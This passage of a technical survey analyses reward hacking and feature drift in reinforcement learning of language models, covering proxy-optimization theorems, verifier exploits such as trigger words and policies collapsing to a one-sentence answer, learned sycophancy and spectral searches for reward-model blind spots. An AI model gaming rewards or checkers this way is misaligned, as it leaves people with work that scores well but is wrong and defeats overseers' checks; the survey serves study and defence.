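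This fits with the level-set result. The highest proxy scores can be reached only in states where the omitted attributes are low, so the curve $m(s)$ must bend down near the top of the scale. For example, if the squares of polish and accuracy can add up to at most 100, raising polish from 0 to 1 lowers the highest possible accuracy by 0.05, while raising polish from 9 to 10 lowers it by 4.4.

How well the theorem applies to a language model depends on which resource is scarce. A correct dose takes no more words than a wrong one, so a length limit doesn't force the policy to trade correct doses for polish. But caveats take words, and checking a dose against the patient's history takes reasoning tokens. The theorem is therefore most relevant to features that require extra length or effort. It also describes optimization carried to its limit, whereas a policy with a KL penalty stops at a finite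 distance from the reference policy, possibly before the peak.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every omitted attribute at its starting value. Every gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but the robot must control attributes that nobody listed. In the second, the person keeps replacing the proxy with one that includes the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. Utility then improves if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly between updates, and if the most sensitive attributes are not already equal in sensitivity. For reward models, a rough counterpart to this repeated updating is collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses, although labelers would have to notice which feature had become scarce.

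Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat effort as the scarce resource and build on a 1991 result by economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who proved that people paid for measurable work shift effort away from work that is hard to measure. Wang and Huang assume that an AI system's behavior partly follows the evaluation and partly follows the designer's real objective. They prove that the system then puts less effort into unevaluated dimensions than it would under the best allocation.

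The loss in total quality can be small. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable but only one is evaluated, quality equals the square root of effort, and behavior follows the two objectives equally. The system then splits its effort 80 to 20, when 50 to 50 would be best. Quality on the unevaluated dimension is 37% below its ideal level, but total quality is only 5% lower. The theorem compares the system with an ideal allocation, not with the same system before training, so it doesn't establish that training makes the unevaluated dimension worse. Some effort serves both dimensions, as when careful reasoning improves both coherence and accuracy. Wang and Huang acknowledge that this overlap reduces the shortfall, though only complete overlap removes it.

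### Proxies that include everything

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't cover a reward model that gives accuracy a small positive weight, because such a model isn't strictly blind to accuracy. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at different rates than people do.

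Fully optimizing such a proxy leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. Cross and colleagues prove that if the feasible states are bounded, optimizing some proxy of this kind brings human value down to $\eta$ or below exactly when some state on the frontier has human value $\eta$ or less. In their example, a restaurant's purchasing agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxy that increases with both is highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. A proxy can therefore cause large losses even if every weight has the correct sign.

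The same paper gives a more pessimistic result for continuous worlds. For any tolerance, and any fraction of states short of all of them, some proxy agrees with human values to within that tolerance on that fraction of states, yet fully optimizing it leads to the worst possible state. The construction adds a very thin spike to the proxy at the state people value least.

These theorems prove that bad proxies exist. Cross and colleagues make clear that the theorems don't show how likely training is to produce one, and they call the spiked proxy unnatural. The KL-penalized optimum also gives such a spike substantial probability only when the KL penalty is weak. If the reference policy produces the bad response with probability one in a billion and the proxy scores it one point above every other response, the optimum produces it half the time only at $1/\beta\approx 21$.

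Leaving a term out of a reward can make it rank policies wrongly even when the remaining terms are right. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the other two. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom, no fixed cleaning plan scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner, so omitting the kitchen looks harmless.

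This safety disappears once the robot can randomize. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 40% of the time earns only 0.4 on the proxy but is worth 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all randomized policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, and when two linear functions don't point the same way, some direction raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds among only the policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. Unhackable proxies outside these two cases are guaranteed to exist only for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this guarantee also requires that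 the policies' action frequencies not all lie on one line, a condition missing from the original statement.

Language models sample their responses, so the negative result applies to them, and any reward with a blind direction is hackable unless it is constant. Hackability means only that some harmful change of policy would raise the proxy. Optimization may not make that change. In the normal-distribution example, a reward for polish alone is hackable because a policy could always gain a little polish and lose a lot of accuracy. But if the correlation between polish and accuracy were +0.4 instead of −0.4, the exact optimum would improve both at every value of $\beta$. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

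### Selection of positive errors

The score has a slope along an undetermined direction, but the preference data did not fix that slope. Suppose a reward model gives a weight $c$ to a feature $f$ that is actually worth nothing and is independent of everything else the model rewards. The covariance of $f$ with the reward is $c\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$, so the policy increases the feature if $c$ is positive and reduces it if $c$ is negative. Either way, the feature's contribution to the score, $cf$, grows at the rate $c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$. The weights may average zero over many retrained reward models, but the resulting overestimates don't, because each policy moves toward the responses that its own reward model overrates.

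In the earlier case, the true weight was 0.5 and its estimate had a standard error of 2. If $f$ is normally distributed with variance 1 among the reference policy's responses, then at $1/\beta=1$ optimization shifts the mean of $f$ by the estimated weight $\hat w$. The learned score rises by $\hat w^2$, which averages 4.25, while the true gain is $0.5\,\hat w$, which averages 0.25. True value falls in the 40% of cases where the estimate has the wrong sign.

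A variance of 1 is a pessimistic assumption. If the training pairs, with their eigenvalue of 0.0001, came from the reference policy, the feature varies just as little across that policy's responses, and optimization would move it by only about $0.00005\,\hat w$.

Rare features don't have this protection. Suppose one in 20,000 of the reference policy's answers tells the patient to take a double dose after missing one. A training set of 10,000 pairs then has about one pair in which only one answer gives this advice, so the learned weight could easily have either sign. Let it be +4 in one training run and −4 in another. At $1/\beta=3$, the advice appears in 89% of answers from the policy trained on the first reward model and almost never in those from the other. Errors of +4 and −4 cancel out, but the average share of bad answers is about 45%. The negative error could at most remove a response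 that hardly ever occurred. (If the errors have heavy tails, such a takeover can cost very little KL divergence.)

Statisticians and economists know this effect as the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. Smith and Winkler's term from 2006 is the optimizer's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how it arises even when a model is highly accurate on its training data. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for a procedure that measures $K$ candidates and keeps the best. On fresh test data, the expected overstatement is

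$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured values, $h^2$ the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. With 100 candidates, $\kappa_K$ is about 2.5, so if half the variance is real, the winner is overrated by 1.25 standard deviations. It is still better than average, because noise of this kind only weakens selection.

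Selecting changes by a noisy measurement does harm when most of the candidates are bad. Suppose a change lowers quality by $e$, and the measurement has normally distributed noise with standard deviation $e$. The change looks like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases the average error is $1.53e$, so the measurement shows an average gain of about $0.5e$ instead of a loss of $e$. Much the same happens with a reward model late in training, when most further changes to a good policy would make it worse.

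These calculations treat errors as random, but a smooth model can also be systematically wrong where it has little data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight line fits historical data accurately and passes the usual checks, including evaluation on held-out data. The line predicts that the most extreme treatment works best, but almost no data come from that end of the range, and the treatment's real benefit is zero. The checks miss the error because they test the line on the old distribution, and choosing the extreme treatment creates a new one. The same thing can happen with a reward model, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that the policy may move toward the region where the model's scores are unreliable.

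Retraining the reward model on the same data can reverse the drift along an undetermined direction, because the new run may learn a weight of the opposite sign. Along a blind direction, the drift depends on how the feature is associated with the rewarded features in the reference policy's answers, so it should be similar each time. Weight decay can turn an undetermined direction into a blind one by shrinking its weight to nearly zero. This stops the policy from exploiting chance errors in the weight, but the feature can still drift, as accuracy did when the reward measured only polish.

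## Feature drift in actual training runs

The exact optimum is determined separately for each prompt, so a feature that doesn't affect the reward can move only if it correlates, among answers to the same prompt, with something that raises the reward. A real training run updates one set of network weights shared by all prompts, using a few sampled answers to each. What a policy learns on some prompts can therefore carry over to others, and sampling noise or a detail of the algorithm can move a feature that has no correlation with the reward. A feature can also drift because it unintentionally raises the reward.

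### Accounting for a feature's movement

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety lab Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures responsible, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. The aim is to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common so that developers can change them.

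In separate work, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a formula for how much each update moves a trait. Let $s_t(x,y)$ be the amount of the trait in a response at step $t$, $T_t$ its average over the policy's responses, and $\omega_t=\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)/\pi_t(y\mid x)$ the factor by which the update changes a response's probability. Then

$$T_{t+1}-T_t=\mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega_t,s_t)+\mathbb{E}_t\big[\omega_t\,(s_{t+1}-s_t)\big].$$

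This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The covariance is the selection term. If half of a policy's answers are flattering, and an update makes each of those 10% more likely and every other answer 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05 and the flattering share rises from 50% to 55%. The other term, transmission, accounts for changes in the trait score of a fixed response. It is zero for any trait a reader can judge from the text, because the text doesn't change. It can matter for a trait that researchers measure from hidden states, since the updated network may represent the same response differently.

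The covariance identity for the exact optimum is the special case of the Price equation in which a small update changes each response's probability in proportion to its reward. The Price equation holds even for a random update, because researchers compute $\omega$ from the update. It measures how far a trait moved but does not establish that the reward moved it, so Soubki and colleagues describe it as an accounting mechanism and not as a forecast.

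One of their experiments does test the reward's role. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on grade-school math problems for 20 GRPO steps and tracked 15 internal features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into more interpretable components. Before training, five of the features correlated positively with reward, five negatively and five hardly at all. Because training changed only the layers above the one they measured, the transmission term stayed at zero. The positively correlated features generally rose, the negatively correlated ones generally fell, and the rest stayed near their starting levels overall. The drift leveled off around steps 3 to 5, although accuracy kept improving. Correlation with reward thus predicted the direction of the drift, but not its size or later course.

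GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma_r$, so a small update moves a feature $f$ at a rate roughly proportional to $\mathrm{Cov}(f,r)/\sigma_r$. If a share $p$ of responses have the feature, that ratio equals $p(1-p)\,a$, where $a$ is the gap in average advantage between responses with and without it. For the same $a$, a feature that half of all responses have moves about 25 times as fast as one that only 1% have. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses similar quantities to predict how behaviors will change: how common a behavior is just before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favors it. With one constant fitted on a single run, its predicted gains in individual reward components had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. Because the reward measures those components, the result is weaker evidence about features the reward ignores.

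Planted errors show the drift more clearly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faults in verifiers, the programs or models that check answers in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In one study, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers containing a trigger. Accuracy ended at 0.6% when the trigger was "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. It stalled at 64.3% when the trigger was "Certainly" as the opening word. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The loss of accuracy tracked the trigger's advantage multiplied by its initial frequency.

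In these runs the reward wrongly favored a word, and accuracy fell as a result. An answer that contains a reliable trigger gets the same reward whether it is right or wrong, so the reward no longer pushes the policy toward correct answers.

### Training against process reward models

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) measured what two kinds of process reward model fail to detect and then trained policies against them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM checks for the first wrong step, so a solution's score is the score of its worst step. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the score is the final estimate.

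The static tests measured how much the score changed when either the question or the solution was edited. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives average changes for the 7-billion-parameter versions.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers changed in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
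| Unrelated question substituted | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Both models correctly ignore rewording, but they react less to an unrelated question than to changed numbers. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* found the same order in other mathematics reward models. The paper that tested Qwen and Skywork is inconsistent about how they compare on unrelated questions. In its text and plots, Qwen mostly keeps its high scores and Skywork's scores usually drop by about 0.8, but the reported averages show a larger drop for Qwen. Either way, at least one model often gives a high score to reasoning about a different problem.

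False assumptions change Skywork's score only slightly, perhaps partly because it estimates the chance of success. In the paper's example, the inserted sentence assumes that two numbers are both greater than 20, and the calculation then proceeds. If the final answer is still right, the assumption should have little effect on that estimate, though it should lower the score from a model that looks for the first error.

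Tiwari and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition. The process reward model's score was the only reward.

With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had collapsed to a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a reward model that scores answers by their mistakes doesn't penalize it. A complete and correct solution could score as high, but a small model rarely produces one for a competition problem. If each step has a 20% chance of containing an error, a ten-step solution is free of errors 11% of the time, and a one-step answer 80% of the time. Shorter answers therefore score higher on average, and the policy learns to stop attempting the problem.

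This is good evidence for drift by association. The reward did not depend on progress toward an answer, and this policy's responses tended to contain errors when they made progress. The static tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because every edit kept a full solution rather than replacing it with an empty remark. The policy also did not need to exploit the reward model's weak reaction to unrelated questions, since its sentence fits any question.

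Similar collapses have occurred with other verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a run against a language-model judge in which 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Against another judge, five of ten runs that differed only in random seed collapsed, mostly to empty answers. Whether training leads a policy to exploit such a flaw can therefore depend on the seed, so one successful run is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

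In training against the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, by contrast, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems in a year's two AIME papers. To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. The original policy's solutions had an average score of 0.246. The trained policy's solutions averaged 0.641 before rewording and 0.472 after it, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording.

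Accuracy barely moved, so the other 57% is not evidence of better reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues describe the trained policy's solutions as elaborate but flawed. This run supports oversensitivity as the mechanism, because the reward favored a mathematical style of writing. It can't show whether optimization would also have reduced accuracy, because nearly every answer was wrong from the start.

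Rewording lowered scores by 0.02 in the static tests and by 0.17 after training, but this doesn't show that optimization uncovered a sensitivity to style that the static tests had missed. The static tests used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, and the smaller one may have been sensitive to style all along. The two models do differ in robustness. When Tiwari and colleagues optimized strings of 100 tokens to raise the scores of eight flawed solutions, the smaller model's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 and the larger one's from 0.29 to 0.35. The same attack lowered the Qwen model's score from 0.66 to 0.44, yet ordinary GRPO easily found its weakness, so resistance to one kind of optimization is a poor guide to resistance to another.

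In another run that Gupta and Joshi list, the policy started with higher accuracy, but training on a process reward model's score reduced it from 71% to 31% on grade-school math problems. Either mechanism could have caused this drop. A gap in the reward doesn't always cause harm. In a programming study whose tests accepted some wrong programs, training inflated the reward by 8.37 points but left held-out accuracy essentially unchanged.

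### Drift under random rewards

If a coin toss decides the reward, every response has an expected reward of one half. All responses then lie in a single level set, and the exact optimum is the reference policy. If a feature still drifts in the same direction across runs, the cause must be the training procedure and the model it starts from.

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that training with random rewards produced large gains in Qwen-Math models on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. Several other model families showed no comparable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews the dispute that followed. The main explanations researchers have proposed are clipping, contamination and model strength.

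Clipping limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, usually to $1+\varepsilon$ times its old value. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with probability 0.6 can gain 0.12, while a token with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Shao and colleagues suggested that this asymmetry strengthens the model's existing tendencies, which helps if those tendencies are good. Chen and colleagues derived a bound on the effect and concluded that clipping bias provides no meaningful learning signal. They argue that clipping makes the policy more deterministic, but that this alone does not guarantee better answers.

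According to the contamination argument, Qwen-Math's training data already included the MATH-500 problems, so random updates merely brought out memorized answers. Wu and colleagues found substantial contamination. However, Chen and colleagues report similar gains in Llama and QwQ models, which is evidence against contamination as a full explanation and contradicts earlier reports that the effect does not transfer. The Llama result is stronger evidence because QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains on synthetically generated problems. Oertell and colleagues dispute the phenomenon itself, attributing the reported gains to algorithmic heuristics and evaluation artifacts. In their experiments, random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made performance worse.

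Chen and colleagues favor model strength as the explanation. Random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right because it produces fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce. Mao and colleagues tested whether this explanation is sufficient by holding the answers fixed. They took two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2, saved shortly before and shortly after its training data became more focused on specific tasks. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, and both checkpoints then trained on both sets with identical random rewards. Each row of the table summarizes 16 runs.

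| Source of answers | Checkpoint in training | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and the same rewards, so answer quality can't be the whole explanation. In the second row, one run produced most of the gain, which weakens that evidence. The best run gained 66.5 points out of about 72 for all 16 runs combined, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. The improvement in the last row doesn't depend on one run, since the other 15 still gained almost 12 points on average.

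In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and end with an answer in a fixed format. Accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they replaced the instruction with random tokens as well, accuracy never exceeded 23% in any evaluation. Neither version used real problems for training, so there were no correct answers to reinforce and no memorized ones to recall. Random updates may have strengthened a behavior that the instruction prompts, such as reasoning step by step or finishing with a readable answer.

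None of the three explanations covers all of these results. The results fit best with drift that depends on the starting model and the prompt and varies greatly between runs. Features that the reward model ignores may therefore drift for reasons other than a correlation with the reward. A researcher who sees tone or accuracy change under a learned reward could train a parallel set of policies on rewards set by coin toss, to see how much of the change occurs anyway.

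Random errors in an otherwise sound reward are less mysterious. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho^-$, regardless of anything else about the answer. If $r^*$ is the correct reward, the average reward that an answer receives is

$$\rho^+ + J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

The covariance of any feature with the reward shrinks by the factor $J$ and keeps its sign as long as $J$ is positive. Learning should therefore slow down without changing direction, and Gupta and Joshi find that it mostly does. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards on 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when there were no reward errors. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, the model did not learn, as the simple theory predicts. The Qwen-Math gains seem to contradict this.

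But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower progress. In another study, where some errors depended on an answer's format, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. The fall is a clear case of feature drift, because a reward for mathematics doesn't measure knowledge of science, but we can't tell from the figures alone whether the format errors or unstable training caused it.

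### Reasoning that the reward never scores

Many training runs base the reward only on the final answer. Under the exact optimum, sound reasoning would become more common only if it were more likely than unsound reasoning to end in a correct answer.

*RightDiff* (2026) compared two versions of a judge model that writes a rationale before choosing between two responses. One was rewarded only for picking the right winner. The other received an extra reward when its rationale identified the right differences between the responses. Over 200 steps, the two earned similar rewards for their verdicts, but the version trained on verdicts alone wrote steadily worse rationales, as scored by the measure used for the extra reward. *RightDiff* attributes this to the judge guessing from surface cues instead of comparing the responses carefully.

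That explanation is drift by association, in which guesses from surface cues receive at least as much reward as careful comparisons and gradually replace them. It is plausible, but the reward curves aren't enough to confirm it. The training procedure could cause the same decline, since the verdict reward doesn't constrain the rationale. Comparing rewards for good and bad rationales on the same pair of responses would help distinguish the two explanations, as would a training run with random rewards.

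When *RightDiff* scored the rationale separately and added that score to the reward for picking the correct winner, the judge still earned some reward for plausible commentary after picking the wrong one, and it made more ungrounded choices.

A logic benchmark in Gupta and Joshi's survey offers firmer evidence about the mechanism. A model must find a general rule that classifies a set of examples, but the checker tests only the resulting labels, so it cannot detect whether an answer generalizes. After reinforcement learning, models often listed the labels one by one instead of stating a rule, on up to 74% of the hard tasks for one model. The checker's reward and the true reward diverged from about step 250. On hard tasks, listing the labels is easier than finding the rule, so passing answers increasingly lack a rule.

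### Spread to prompts where the reward did not apply

Soubki and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the policy's choice was correct. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, they tested the policy on 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and measured how much more often it chose a wrong option when the prompt suggested that option.

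Policies trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. The effect was near zero by the end of training in the runs where suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, and in a control without suggestions. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so a policy gains nothing by following it.

Covariance within a single prompt can't explain this sycophancy. On a question with a wrong suggestion, agreement gets a reward of 0 and the right answer gets 1, so agreement would be rarer at the exact optimum for that question. The policy learned to agree because agreement was rewarded on other questions. It was presumably too weak at arithmetic to tell good suggestions from bad ones, and the same weights produced its answers to both. The reward was correct on every question, so an audit of individual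 scores would have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar spread in deployed models, but of a feature that the reward wrongly favored. Beginning with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. They were concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional personality with a playful style, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as elsewhere.

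OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The habit therefore came from an oversensitivity in the reward, which was supposed to measure playfulness but also gave higher scores for particular words.

OpenAI applied that reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet during training the creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. We would expect this if training had raised the network's general tendency to produce these words. Adding a constant to a rare word's logit (the raw score that a language model turns into a probability) multiplies its frequency by about the same factor everywhere. If a word triples from one response in a hundred under the Nerdy prompt, it also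 triples from one in several thousand without it, but the second change is much harder to notice.

Training on the models' own outputs probably made the habit more persistent. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

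This evidence is good for the origin of the habit but somewhat weaker for its spread. OpenAI says the evidence suggests that the habit transferred from Nerdy training, but it reports no otherwise identical run without the reward. Blindness may have played a secondary part. If the rewards on other prompts didn't depend on whether a response mentioned goblins, they wouldn't have reduced the word's use.

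*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an intervention of the kind the goblin account lacks. It studies policies that acquire a trait of the judge model whose scores they train on. It isolates the cause by scoring every response with two judges that differ in the trait. It splits the original judge's score into the average of the two scores, $c$, and half their difference, $s$, then trains on $r=c+\alpha s$. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the original judge's score, and $\alpha=0$ leaves only what the judges share.

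With $\alpha=0$, the trait stopped transferring in both tested settings, although the policy moved as far from its starting point as before. The difference between the judges made up only a few percent of the reward's variance. The judge's score depended on the trait, but anyone who examined only the main sources of variation in the reward could easily have concluded that the score was blind to it.

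## Finding blind directions with spectral methods

Matched pairs reveal a blind direction only if someone thinks of the feature first, but spectral methods can search without a list of features. They compute a matrix from the model or its training and find the matrix's eigenvectors or singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions ranked by strength. Researchers use three matrices, and a small eigenvalue or singular value means something different for each.

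| Matrix | What it measures | Meaning of a small value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How far the output moves after a small change to the input or hidden state | The model barely responds to the change |
| Feature covariance | How much the training responses vary in each direction | The data contain little information about the change's reward |
| Parameter update | How training has changed the network's weights | Training has hardly changed the network in this direction |

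The covariance of the training pairs and the sensitivity of the score can identify different blind directions. For example, if a dose varies widely in the training pairs but the labelers ignored it, the covariance is large along that direction, but the score barely responds to it.

### Changes that a model barely registers

Let $A$ be a model's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. A small step $v$ in the input changes the output by about $Av$, whose squared length is $v^\top F v$ with $F=A^\top A$. If the outputs contain Gaussian noise of constant size, $F$ is proportional to the Fisher information, which measures how easily an ideal observer of the outputs could detect the step. Among small steps of equal length, the most noticeable is along the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue, and the least noticeable is along the one with the smallest.

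In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) computed these two extremes for models of human vision and tested them on people. For a photograph, $F$ is too large to store, but its product with a vector is easy to compute. They started from random noise, then repeatedly multiplied by $F$ and rescaled the result until it converged to the top eigenvector. Repeating this with $F-\lambda_{\max}I$ gives the bottom eigenvector.

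Observers then saw a photograph and a distorted copy for one second each and chose the more distorted one. The detection threshold was the strength of distortion at which an observer chose correctly 75% of the time. If a model matches human vision, the thresholds for its two extreme distortions should differ by a factor of $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}}$. For example, if the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, the threshold for the least noticeable distortion should be ten times the threshold for the most noticeable one.

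Several of the models had learned to predict people's ratings of distorted images. On held-out ratings, the predictions of a generic neural network with 436,908 parameters had a correlation of 0.86 with people's ratings, compared with 0.82 for a 12-parameter model of early visual processing. But when eigen-distortions of six photographs were tested on 19 observers, the 12-parameter model did much better than the generic network. The generic network also did somewhat worse than the early layers of VGG16, a network trained only to recognize objects. The distortions predicted to be least noticeable were generally easier for people to see when they came from VGG16's deeper layers, so those layers were blind to changes that people notice.

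Two reward models with equal accuracy on held-out judgments could have very different blind directions, because the held-out examples rarely contain the changes that either model is blind to.

Unlike a vision model with many outputs, a reward model has one output, so $A$ is a single row, the gradient $g$ of the score, and $F=gg^\top$ has only one nonzero eigenvalue. The other eigenvalues are all zero, so the method can't rank their directions. Averaging $gg^\top$ over many responses can help, since the smallest eigenvalues of the average belong to directions that hardly change any response's score. But this works only in earlier layers, because every response has the same gradient, $\eta$, at the head's input.

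### Comparing the model with people

A small eigenvalue doesn't show that a feature matters, since it may belong to a correct invariance. To find harmful blindness, one needs a second matrix $H$ that describes how sensitive people are, and then looks for the direction with the largest ratio of human to model sensitivity:

$$\max_v \frac{v^\top H v}{v^\top F v}, \qquad\text{which is solved by}\qquad Hv=\lambda Fv.$$

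This is a generalized eigenvalue problem. *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) credits Zhou and colleagues (2023) with the idea of comparing two systems this way.

Suppose answers can change in dose or in wording, in that order, and

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}0.04&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0.0004\end{pmatrix}.$$

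A unit change in dose moves the score by 0.2 and the pharmacist's judgment by 2. A unit change in wording moves the score by 0.1 and the judgment by 0.02. The smallest eigenvalue of $F$ belongs to wording, so an analysis of the model alone would pick out wording, where the near-invariance is harmless. The generalized eigenvalues are $4/0.04=100$ for dose and $0.0004/0.01=0.04$ for wording, and the larger one correctly identifies dose as the blind direction.

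With a single score and a single human judgment, $F=gg^\top$ and $H=hh^\top$, where $h$ is the gradient of the evaluator's judgment. Adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the diagonal of $F$ keeps the ratio finite, and the best direction is then $(gg^\top+\varepsilon I)^{-1}h$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this direction approaches that of the part of $h$ perpendicular to $g$, unless the two gradients are parallel. For example, when the reward is polish alone and the true value is $0.3p+a$, we have $g=(1,0)$ and $h=(0.3,1)$, and the limit is the accuracy direction.

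Obtaining $h$ is the hard part, because a pharmacist's judgment can't be differentiated. A researcher would have to estimate $h$ from ratings of edited answers, which takes an enormous number of ratings when there are thousands of dimensions. Restricting the search to a few candidate features makes it feasible, but requires the kind of list that spectral methods were meant to avoid.

Feather and colleagues extend the comparison to any number of models. They choose a pair of changes $u$ and $v$, called principal distortions, so that the log ratio of a model's sensitivities to them varies as much as possible across the models. In one experiment on 100 images, the image classifier AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured areas, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth areas. They inspected the distortions by eye but did not test them with observers, so the evidence from human judgments comes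 only from the eigen-distortions.

Applying principal distortions to reward models retrained on the same data should be a good way to find undetermined directions, since the models would respond to them differently. It would miss any direction to which all the models are equally blind.

### Following a path of constant output

One can also look for large changes to an input that barely affect a model's output. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) introduced level-set traversal, which changes one image into another while keeping a classifier's confidence nearly constant. Each step takes the difference between the current image and the target and removes the part parallel to the confidence gradient, since only that part changes the confidence to first order. The algorithm then moves the image a fraction of the way along what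 remains and adds a small correction that raises the confidence, to compensate for curvature.

The algorithm started from a picture of a goose and moved toward one of a Scottish terrier. It reached a picture that looks like the terrier but that a ResNet-50 network still labeled "goose" with high confidence. This worked for almost any pair of images. Confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the original picture to the final one, averaging 0.96 over about 1,000 starting images with five targets each. With ordinary adversarial examples, confidence collapsed partway along such a line.

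The network labels ordinary photographs of terriers correctly, and the final picture differs from one of them by a faint pattern. The picture is therefore also an ordinary adversarial example, and it doesn't show that the network can't tell a goose from a terrier. Jacobsen and colleagues' spheres have the same ambiguity.

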